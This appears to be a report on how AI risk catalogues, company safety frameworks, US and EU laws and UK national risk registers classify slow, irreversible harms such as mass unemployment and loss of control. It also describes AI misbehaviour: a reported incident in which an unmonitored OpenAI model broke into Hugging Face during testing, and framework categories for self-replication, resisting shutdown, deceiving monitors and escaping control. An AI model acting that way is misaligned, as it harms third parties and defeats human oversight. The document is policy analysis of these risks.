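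Catalogues also use the same category names differently. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) follow the European Union's AI Act and use "systemic" for large-scale risks to society, including loss of control. Bengio and colleagues do not list loss of control under systemic risks in the *International AI Safety Report*, and they point out that the Act uses the word differently.

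The *International AI Safety Report* contains more information about uncertainty than its categories suggest. Each section lists gaps in the evidence, and the introduction separates risks with robust evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from risks for which researchers still rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Readers have to read the section on a risk to learn how well experts understand it.

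### Irreversibility as a category or a degree of severity

In a rapid review of academic work on systemic AI risks, Uuk and colleagues selected 86 of the 1,781 documents they found and identified 13 categories and 50 sources of risk. One category, "Irreversible change", covers deep and lasting harm to a society's institutions, customs and relationships that may be very hard or impossible to reverse. Other categories include "Control", which covers AI systems that act against human interests, and "Economy", which covers labour market disruption and other economic harm.

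Making irreversibility its own category makes it harder to see in risks listed under other categories. Loss of control may be the clearest example of an irreversible AI harm, but it is listed under "Control". The definition also covers both damage that people could repair at great cost and damage that they could not repair at all.

Some of the 50 sources of risk concern missing knowledge. One is that harm is hard to perceive, measure and recognise because it "often manifests subtly or over the long term", and another is that the course of AI development is unpredictable. These entries describe why AI risks in general are hard to assess, but do not grade how uncertain each one is. Uuk and colleagues also generalise about speed when they compare systemic risks with climate change and call them usually cumulative. That description fits the erosion of trust in institutions better than it fits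 their "Warfare" category, which includes nuclear weapons. They describe the risks found in the literature and do not judge how plausible each one is.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier made permanence part of severity itself. His grid, which Grey and Segerie reproduce from 2012, has five levels of scope:

- personal
- local
- global
- trans-generational (numerous generations)
- pan-generational (all or almost all future generations)

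Its three levels of severity are imperceptible, endurable and crushing. "Crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. One person's fatal accident is therefore personal and crushing, and human extinction is pan-generational and crushing.

Bostrom's grid makes the most lasting disasters easy to find, but it does not separate persistence from irreversibility. Pollution that harms people for 200 years and then clears could have the same scope as pollution that lasts just as long because nobody can remove it. A mild injury would be classed as endurable whether it healed or was permanent. The grid also has no axis for how quickly a harm begins or how well people understand it.

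On Grey and Segerie's severity scale, catastrophic risks affect roughly 10% of the world's population or more but allow eventual recovery, while existential risks prevent humanity from ever recovering its full potential. The scale has no category for smaller irreversible harms, such as the death of a minority language.

Grey and Segerie first list mass unemployment among catastrophic risks, from which societies can generally recover, but later suggest that the displacement of workers could be permanent. Both statements could be true of different scenarios, so a single entry for mass unemployment cannot cover both. Workers might find new jobs after a severe slump, or AI might permanently do almost all work more cheaply than people.

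### Sudden and gradual harm

Grey and Segerie separate systemic risks by speed. In a "decisive" failure, connected systems cross a threshold and collapse quickly. In an "accumulative" one, small changes add up. The distinction draws partly on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's argument about gradual paths to catastrophe. Their five accumulative risks are mass unemployment, the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, the locking-in of present values, and people's growing dependence on AI. A reader can use this catalogue to look up slow systemic risks, but not slow forms of misuse or misalignment, which it doesn't divide by speed.

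Chin describes six catastrophic risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate entries, by seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether it comes from an AI system's ability or its failure
- entity: whether humans, AI or both cause it
- polarity: whether one agent or several are involved
- linearity: whether the causal path is simple or includes feedback and chain reactions
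- reach: whether it affects outsiders
- order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

None of Chin's seven dimensions covers speed, reversibility or uncertainty, though Chin cites an earlier scheme that includes reversibility and timeframe among its dimensions of harm. Using linearity as a substitute for speed would mislead a planner, although it looks like the closest of the seven. Chin classifies environmental damage from data centres as linear, even though it builds up continuously and no single event sets it off. A market crash can involve many feedback loops and be over in minutes.

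The profile for gradual loss of control is also inconsistent. Chin leaves its competency and order variable in the text but lists them as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table, so someone who copied only the table would treat both as settled.

Chin also traces each risk from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. Calling the displacement an event suggests that it happens at a particular time, though it could take decades. This sequence also makes mass unemployment a step towards loss of control, whereas most catalogues list the two separately.

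Chin disagrees with Grey and Segerie about how to classify the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value, then rebounded, all in less than half an hour. Grey and Segerie use it as an example of a decisive failure, while Chin uses it as a historical parallel for gradual loss of control, because the shift to automated trading had taken years.

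Both are partly right, because the weakness built up over years and the damage came in minutes. A catalogue would need a separate field for each. A regulator could have used those years to install automatic halts to trading, but during the crash people had almost no time to decide anything.

### Reversibility and probability in two 2026 schemes

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026), a short conference paper, lists more than 66 types of harm in 11 categories. It ranks the categories from least to most reversible and estimates how long each kind of harm lasts, with "medium-term" meaning one to ten years and "long-term" meaning generational or permanent.

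Environmental harm ranks as the least reversible. Financial and occupational harm, which includes job loss, ranks as the most reversible, because people can find new work or receive compensation, insurance or welfare. That is reasonable for one worker who loses a job while other employers are hiring, but doubtful for mass unemployment, when there may be too few jobs to return to and fewer wages to tax for welfare.

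Ranking whole categories causes the same difficulty elsewhere. Physical and medical harm, for example, has a single rank, third from the top, although it covers both a bruise and a death. The ranks also come with short descriptions rather than measured recovery times.

The duration estimates need even more care, since most of the notes seem to be in the wrong rows. For instance, a note about data breaches appears beside physical infrastructure. The notes follow the order of the categories' code numbers, so Khan and Prithula may have sorted the table by reversibility without moving the notes to match. Khan and Prithula also name "manifestation latency", a long delay before a harm appears, but don't score it.

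*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds probabilities to the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts spread their probability for each risk over five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level without extra safeguards.

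A low count in the repository doesn't necessarily mean that a risk is minor. Competition among AI developers makes up about 1% of the entries in the 2025 version, but the experts judged it to be among the five most severe risks.

Asking for a spread of probabilities keeps information that a single score would lose. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval applies to that average and does not measure the quality of the underlying evidence. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

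The five-year limit understates harms that build slowly. Suppose automation costs workers $5 billion in its first year, and the annual loss grows by $5 billion each year. The total is $75 billion after five years, which is below the catastrophic threshold, but $1,050 billion after 20 years. Even an expert who predicted these losses exactly would have to rate the harm below catastrophic on financial grounds.

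The experts did not rate reversibility separately, so the 24 risks cannot be sorted by it. The severity scale reflects permanence only in one example of a catastrophe, "authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues concede might belong with losses far larger than a million deaths. One expert also commented that concentrated power could be hard to reverse.

### What a reader can retrieve

The table shows whether a reader could use each catalogue's categories or ratings to pick out slow, irreversible or poorly understood risks.

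| Catalogue | Main basis for sorting | Slow onset | Irreversibility | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Scope and severity | No | Partly, through "crushing" severity | No |
| MIT repository (Slattery and colleagues) | Cause and subject | No | No | No |
| Uuk and colleagues | Type and source of systemic risk | No | One category, for social change | No, only general sources of uncertainty |
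| Chin | Seven dimensions | For loss of control only | No | No |
| Grey and Segerie | Cause and severity | For systemic risks only | For existential risks only | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) | Cause | No | Only in the definition of loss of control | In the text, as evidence gaps |
| Khan and Prithula | Type of harm | No | Yes, one rank per category | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | The MIT subdomains | No | No | Yes, as probabilities over five years |

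A planner could fill some of these gaps by copying the MIT database, which is free to use, and adding columns for onset, delay, reversibility and strength of evidence. At ten minutes an entry, one person would need about 290 hours to rate all 1,725 risks, and a second person would need to repeat the work to show where judgements differ. Rating only the 24 subdomains would take an afternoon. But the subdomain on inequality and employment ranges from worse working conditions to the automation of jobs across the economy, so the planner would first have to split it into scenarios.

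## Which slow or irreversible AI harms do company rules and laws cover?

Company safety rules and laws, unlike risk catalogues, require someone to test for, reduce or report the harms they list. The people who write them therefore select a few risks, and whether they include slow or irreversible harms depends on the criteria they use.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for dangerous abilities in its most advanced models, often called frontier models. OpenAI pays closest attention to its "Tracked Categories". An ability belongs there if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

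- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm
- measurable: tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage
- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021
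- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it

The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too.

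Abilities that do not meet a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm can become "Research Categories". OpenAI studies these and tries to develop tests for them, but they have no High or Critical thresholds of their own.

### Loss of control under the five criteria

Loss of control is not a Tracked Category, but OpenAI covers parts of it under self-improvement, an AI system's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI worries that new abilities and dangers could appear faster than its staff can identify and limit them, until people can no longer control the system. This scenario is plausible, could be severe, and was impossible with the tools of 2021. It also meets the last criterion, even if it unfolds slowly, because OpenAI considers the risk "potentially irremediable".

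Measurability is harder. For self-improvement, OpenAI can compare the pace of its research with the pace in 2024. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it works as a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. It also reaches the threshold if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and gives the example of repeating the advance from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

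A lagging indicator is poorly suited to irreversible harm. If each generation took four weeks, about three new ones would appear in the three months before anyone could confirm that the pace had lasted. The leading indicator would give earlier warning, but only if the tests can detect a superhuman researcher when one appears.

OpenAI lists other parts of loss of control only as Research Categories. One is autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources. Another is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or programs that monitor the model. OpenAI used to group autonomous replication with self-improvement under "Model Autonomy", but separated them because it thought its account of how replication could cause severe harm was not developed enough for it to track replication.

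A severe, irreversible harm can receive less attention because experts understand it poorly. The categories are not fully separate, however, since a model with High or Critical abilities in any Tracked Category also needs a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI requires these safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber abilities, because a model that could break through security might also disable detection of every other risk.

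### Mass unemployment under the five criteria

Mass unemployment meets the plausibility criterion, which requires only an identifiable causal path. AI systems could do more and more paid tasks at lower cost, employers could replace workers with them, and too few new jobs could appear. Whether this will happen is disputed.

OpenAI could measure how many paid tasks a model can do, but job losses also depend on prices, laws, how quickly firms reorganise, and what displaced workers do next. Two countries using the same model could have very different unemployment rates, so a test of the model would be only a rough guide to the potential for harm.

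Severity is easier to establish. If five million workers each lost $40,000 a year, together they would lose $200 billion in the first year. That would meet the threshold if lost wages count as economic damage. The framework does not specify whether an assessor should subtract gains to other people, such as higher profits or cheaper goods.

The harm would probably also count as net new. Recessions have caused high unemployment without AI, but employers could not have automated work across the whole economy with the tools of 2021.

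The last criterion is the main obstacle. Unemployment that spreads over ten years is not instantaneous, so it would meet the criterion only if no feasible measure could remedy the harm. Governments could respond with benefits, training or public jobs. If AI permanently did almost all work more cheaply than people, taxes on its owners might replace lost incomes but not the jobs. OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether replacing incomes alone would count as a remedy.

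### What the fifth criterion excludes

The word "or" in "instantaneous or irremediable" keeps some slow harms within the framework:

| | Feasible remedy | No feasible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate harm | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |
| Slow harm | Fails | Meets the criterion |

The criterion therefore excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the five criteria as a way to pick out abilities that the company should prioritize preparing for in advance. Preparing before a model's release is less necessary if people can notice a harm as it grows and repair it later, so the exclusion is sensible.

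But an assessor has to judge in advance whether a remedy will be feasible. This judgement is least reliable for slow harms, because people are tempted to count on a future remedy, as in Klinke and Renn's Cassandra class. A possible remedy can also go unused. For example, a government might be able to afford support for displaced workers but fail to agree on a tax to pay for it. Whether such a remedy counts as feasible depends on whether the assessor considers political limits as well as technical and financial ones.

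In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi traces the criterion to Meta. He agrees that a harm people can deal with after it starts is a good candidate for exclusion. But he objects that persuasion by AI could be impossible to stop or undo once it began, and that OpenAI may put off dealing with dangers until it is too late.

OpenAI tracked persuasion until the 2025 version, when it removed the category because the risks did not "fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion they failed, but it argued that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. The only technical explanation Thezvi could find was the fifth criterion. His objection seems strongest for a gradual loss of trust in elections or news. No single false message would do irreparable damage, but by the time the combined effect was obvious, people might no longer trust the institutions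 that would have to repair it.

### Changes since August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. As background, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold, and a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

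The incident exposes a weakness in any rule that bases safeguards on measured ability. A company that underestimates a model may also omit the precautions that would have revealed the mistake. OpenAI's rules partly allow for this by treating a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. The company has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. Uncertainty about a tracked ability therefore leads to more caution, but a risk may not be tracked at all if it is unclear how to measure it.

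The changes announced in August mainly concern fast events and the training of models. They include monitoring intended to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers write structured arguments backed by evidence before continuing certain training runs. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage of development or deployment to the next.

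The April 2025 list of five criteria appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. On 30 November, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability, and the first requirement would be that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. The stated purpose of these limits is to keep people in control, though they might also slow automation.

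### A second OpenAI list for regulators

OpenAI has another set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

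The two documents show how much a list of risks depends on its selection criteria. The *Preparedness Framework* excludes persuasion because it doesn't meet the criteria, but the document for regulators covers much of it as harmful manipulation. The *Preparedness Framework* also splits loss of control between its tracked and research categories, while the document for regulators gives it a single category with three tiers. At the lowest tier, a model can complete complex tasks but deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At the highest, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can try to escape human control without its human monitors noticing.

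Listed risks are not necessarily assessed equally well. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, but describes its tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and for many manipulation risks it considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing beforehand. The loss of control tiers measure what a model can do, but not how long people would have to react or whether they could regain control. Neither document includes unemployment in its list of categories.

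### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also organise their rules around dangerous abilities. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also takes an exploratory approach to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

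Neither company uses OpenAI's fifth criterion as a formal test, yet both arrive at a similar list, so removing the words "instantaneous or irremediable" from that criterion would probably not be enough to bring unemployment into company rules. All three companies identify something a model might do and set the level of ability at which they must add safeguards. Unemployment results from the combined decisions of many employers using many models, so it is hard to say which model reached that level.

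### Speed and reversibility in the European code

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the act. It lists the same four risks as OpenAI's document for regulators, including loss of control, which providers that sign the code must assess for every model the code covers.

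The code also lists characteristics that make a risk systemic. The essential ones come from the Act: the risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale. The code adds six contributing characteristics, none of which is required. The table applies them to mass unemployment that builds up over a decade.

| Contributing characteristic | Does mass unemployment have it? |
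|---|---|
| Grows with the model's abilities | Yes |
| Grows with the number of users | Yes |
| High velocity: the risk can materialise faster than people can respond | Probably not |
| Compounding or cascading | Possibly, if unemployed people spend less and other firms lose customers |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Depends on the scenario |
| A few actors or events can cause large effects | Probably not |

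The characteristics only contribute to a judgement, so a slow harm can qualify. A speed criterion still makes slow harms look less urgent, which is reasonable if people use the extra time to prepare. But speed matters only relative to how long the response takes. If unemployment takes five years to become severe and a new benefits system takes seven years to design, approve and introduce, unemployment will be severe before the system is ready.

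The code treats reversibility more broadly than OpenAI does. It includes lasting changes that would take extraordinary effort or resources to repair, as well as those that nobody could repair. An assessor could therefore count mass unemployment as hard to reverse even if an expensive remedy existed.

Labour effects can also be covered because providers have to look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, including risks to society as a whole. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) likewise assesses the four main categories and then provides for identifying additional systemic risks, which it defines to include harm to "society at large". A provider could examine unemployment at that step, but it would have to raise the subject itself. It could also argue that job losses caused by cheap, ordinary models are not specific to the most capable ones.

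The AI Act regulates AI systems that employers use to recruit, evaluate or dismiss workers. Those rules can protect an applicant from an unfair rejection, but they do not limit how many jobs a firm automates.

### Single incidents in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of three things:

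- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk uses the same financial threshold and the words "single incident", but refers to more than 50 deaths and leaves out injuries. It gives such incidents as examples of severe harm, so it could also cover other cases.

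California's definition does not cover accumulated harm because its threshold applies to each incident separately. Suppose a model evades its developer's control and causes 40 unconnected accidents over two years, each killing three people. None of these accidents would come close to the threshold, although together they would kill 120 people. A single accident that killed 51 people would meet it. The state could argue that a coordinated series of events is one incident, but that argument gets weaker as the events become further apart in time and their causes differ more.

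SB 53 covers some forms of loss of control, because evading human control is one of the acts it lists. Developers must also report a loss of control that kills or physically injures even one person. But the law may not cover a gradual loss of control. If officials and managers handed over more decisions to AI each year until nobody could take them back, the model might never have evaded human control, and there might be no incident to report.

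Mass unemployment falls outside the law for three separate reasons. It does not result from a single incident, lost wages are not property damage in the ordinary sense, and lawfully replacing workers is not one of the listed acts. Deleting "single incident" from the law would let the 40 accidents count together, but the law would still not cover unemployment.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm also had to come from weapons or from conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, so unemployment would not have counted. The bill did not limit the harm to a single incident, so the 120 deaths in the example could have met the threshold if the model's conduct amounted to a crime.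 Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, and the final definition appears to share the single-incident limit.

General laws can cover harms that these definitions miss. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the complaint alleges poor security and monitoring created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general called the attack one of 80 known incidents, which suggests that he sees a pattern as part of the problem. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI. Even a win for the state would do little about unemployment, because a plaintiff would have to show that a particular developer acted unlawfully and caused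 a definite share of the job losses.

### Should these rules cover slow harms?

Narrow criteria have advantages. A company can test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon and refuse to release it if it does, but it cannot set unemployment benefits or create public jobs. If it withholds a model to protect employment, employers may buy a similar one from a competitor. Regulators also need a threshold that courts can apply. "More than 50 people in a single incident" is one, while "serious harm to employment" would leave developers guessing how many job losses were too many and which ones they were responsible for.

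A short list of risks also helps companies focus on the worst ones. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that these risks get attention in proportion to their size. Engineers who had to assess every social effect of a model might have less time to check whether it could soon cause a disaster.

Each institution can have a good reason for leaving slow harms to another, so all of them can follow their own rules without any being required to watch for the harm. A developer can leave unemployment to governments because the remedies are public policy. Lawmakers can leave it out of AI safety laws because there is no incident, and a labour ministry may treat it as an ordinary economic problem until the statistics change.

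The argument for narrow criteria is convincing for deciding whether to release a model, but weaker for deciding what information to collect. Developers can see which tasks customers give to their models, often before the effects on employment appear in official statistics. A law could require developers to report this without making them responsible for the unemployment rate, and a ministry could be responsible for the response. None of the definitions of catastrophic or systemic risk discussed here assigns responsibility for either the reporting or the response.

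The table compares the coverage of the two hazards.

| Instrument | Main basis for inclusion | Loss of control | Mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Five criteria | Partly, mainly through self-improvement | Not tracked; could qualify only if measurable and irremediable |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Legal requirements | Yes, with mostly exploratory tiers | Not listed |
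| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Dangerous abilities | Yes, through sabotage and automated research | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Dangerous abilities | Yes, through AI research and resistance to human direction | Not listed |
| EU *Code of Practice* | Four named risks, plus others that providers identify | Yes, by name | Only if a provider identifies it as a systemic risk |
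| California's SB 53 | Listed acts and damage from a single incident | Yes, if the model evades control and could cause enough damage at once | Excluded |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's after amendment | Apparently the same as in California | Excluded |

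## How do national risk registers classify AI?

A law such as SB 53 makes developers responsible for certain harms, but governments have to cope with a harm whoever is responsible. Many therefore keep a national risk register, a list of dangers for which ministries, emergency services and businesses should prepare. The United Kingdom puts sudden emergencies in one document and slow-building problems in another, and it has put AI mainly in the second.

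### How a danger gets onto the British register

The UK government assesses the most serious risks to the country in the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest public version, its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Each risk belongs to the ministry that deals with the subject day to day. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials there estimate the risk's impact and likelihood, and panels of scientific and technical experts then review these estimates.

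For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes one of the new scenarios, in which an attacker installs destructive software in a water company's control systems, the company can no longer monitor or control those systems, and recovery takes several months. The Cabinet Office also lists the capabilities that responders would need, so local planners can compare them with what is available.

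A single scenario can mislead planners. Before Covid-19, for example, officials modelled their worst-case pandemic on influenza. The Cabinet Office has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

The UK Government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years, but malicious risks over two years because they change faster. Two risks with the same annual probability can therefore get different ratings. If an accident and an attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any one year, the accident has a 9.6% chance of happening at least once in five years, which puts it in the 5–25% band. The attack has a 4.0% chance of happening at least once in two years, which puts it one band lower.

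An attack by an AI system acting on its own fits neither period well, because it has no human attacker but isn't an ordinary technical fault either. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* describes the break-in at Hugging Face as one of several incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, autonomously hacked into outside systems. An assessor would have to choose a period for such an attack, and that choice alone could move the risk to another band.

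The impact score covers seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. It does not cover reversibility, so readers cannot tell from the score whether the country would recover.

### A separate method for chronic risks

The UK's risk register covers acute risks, which are discrete events severe enough to need an emergency response. In July 2025 the government published a companion document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, on longer-term challenges that erode the economy, community, way of life or security. It lists 26 chronic risks under seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. They include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI. Only 25 have a published assessment, because officials were still reviewing the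 entry on end-to-end encryption.

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed a new method for these risks because they considered traditional probabilistic assessment less effective for systemic and lasting problems. The probability of a heatwave of a given severity within five years is well defined. But biodiversity loss is already happening, so its probability is 100%, and that figure doesn't indicate how far the loss will go or what else it will damage.

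The teams first gathered evidence and asked officials and academics to challenge it. They then described possible futures, using existing government scenarios where they could and holding workshops where none existed. Finally, they mapped which risks were most likely to affect one another. The map for AI connects it to two acute risks (cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks) and five chronic ones, including fraud and disinformation.

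This method suits risks whose probability nobody can estimate well, but it makes them hard to rank. The UK Government gives AI no score for likelihood or impact, so a minister could not use the document to decide whether AI deserves more money than plant pests. Officials intended it as a planning exercise, and they suggest that organisations combine several chronic risks into a short story and trace its consequences over 20 years or more. In their example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies try to hire more security staff, but too few people have the skills, so many remain exposed.

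### Five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science used a similar approach in 2023, when it wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. The scenarios combine different assumptions about what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get on with one another.

- **Unpredictable advanced AI:** developers release powerful but unpredictable models that anyone can download, and both accidents and misuse cause serious harm.
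- **AI disrupts the workforce:** companies automate many tasks with capable but specialised systems, and the public turns against them.
- **AI "Wild West":** many groups run moderately capable systems, including tools made for crime, and the authorities struggle to keep up.
- **Advanced AI on a knife edge:** highly capable systems spread quickly through the economy, and one may be so general that nobody can test it for every use.
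- **AI disappoints:** progress is slower than people expected, and investors lose interest.

The scenarios have no probabilities. Officials use them to check whether a policy would work under different conditions. A retraining programme for office workers would be valuable in the second scenario and largely unnecessary in the fifth. A duty to report serious AI accidents would help in at least the first, third and fourth, so the case for it depends less on predicting which scenario will occur. But the scenarios can't show how much to spend on a policy that is useful in only one of them.

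Mass unemployment and loss of control would come closest to the second and fourth scenarios. Writing separate scenarios let the office describe both without first deciding whether AI as a whole was an acute or a chronic risk.

### What the chronic analysis covers under AI

The AI chapter of the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* focuses on the most capable models. It covers biased decisions, privacy, disinformation, crime, cyber attacks, energy use and concentrated market power, as well as possible large gains in productivity.

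It describes the extent of job displacement and the number of new roles as uncertain. It says repetitive jobs, for example in finance and insurance, are likely to be especially easy to automate, and that falling employment could reduce income tax receipts. But it also says advanced AI could lead companies to combine human and AI work more often than they replace people entirely. These statements are compatible if the effects differ between occupations, but they are not a forecast.

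The chapter recommends monitoring the effect of AI on employment. Its examples of measures already under way are an AI laboratory in the health service, a research programme on AI security, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. None of these would help a worker who lost a job to automation. The government presents them only as examples and may have employment policies elsewhere, but a planner relying on this chapter would find no response to its warning about jobs.

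The chapter does not mention loss of control. The closest passage is a general warning that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. The chapter gives some indication of timing, listing disinformation under short-term developments and the extent of job displacement under longer-term uncertainties, but it does not distinguish reversible harms from irreversible ones.

### Where the government keeps loss of control

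AI first appeared in the UK's National Risk Register in 2023. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed in 2023 UK National Risk* (2023) reports that the government described AI's effects as "spanning chronic and acute". Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI.

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit the government either way in his written answer of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* also covered it. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept a separate AI Risk Register, which included loss-of-control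 scenarios.

The department's register goes back to 2023. According to Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, another written answer, a new team of policymakers and AI experts set it up to track individual risks to national security, the economy and society, and to reduce their likelihood and impact. In early 2024, the department promised to start publishing the register that spring, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Two years later, Jarvis did not mention a public version. Local emergency services and businesses need access to such scenarios to prepare for them.

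Officials were also studying loss of control outside the registers. On 5 March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied to a question about how departments coordinate their preparations for it. The reply said that many experts took the possibility seriously and referred to research at the AI Security Institute (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### AI in the 2026 register

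In its guide to the July 2026 edition of the National Risk Register, the UK Government again gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. It also treats AI as a factor that can worsen acute risks, because AI can help attackers automate cyber attacks and allow less skilled people to carry them out. The new entries include cyber attacks on water companies and data infrastructure, and a "digital resilience failure" inspired by the worldwide computer outage of July 2024.

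The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* reports seven additions in total. Both this announcement and the guide discuss AI, and the guide lists what officials consider the most significant risks, but neither mentions loss of control. The government therefore seems not to have made loss of control an acute scenario.

| | *National Risk Register* (2026) | *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) |
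|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Sudden emergencies | Lasting, gradual problems |
| Time frame | Two or five years | Short and longer term, without fixed dates |
| Method | Worst-case scenario, scored for likelihood and impact | Evidence, possible futures and maps of connections |
| Role of AI | Makes other risks more likely or severe | One of the 26 risks |
| Loss of control | Apparently no scenario | Absent from the AI chapter |
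| Job losses from AI | Apparently no scenario | Discussed as uncertain |
| Reversibility | No separate score | No separate score |

The two documents are connected because whenever officials update an acute risk, they have to show how chronic risks such as AI affect it. This should work well for cyber attacks, since an official can raise the estimated likelihood as AI makes attacks easier. It works less well for a new kind of emergency, because there is no existing entry to revise.

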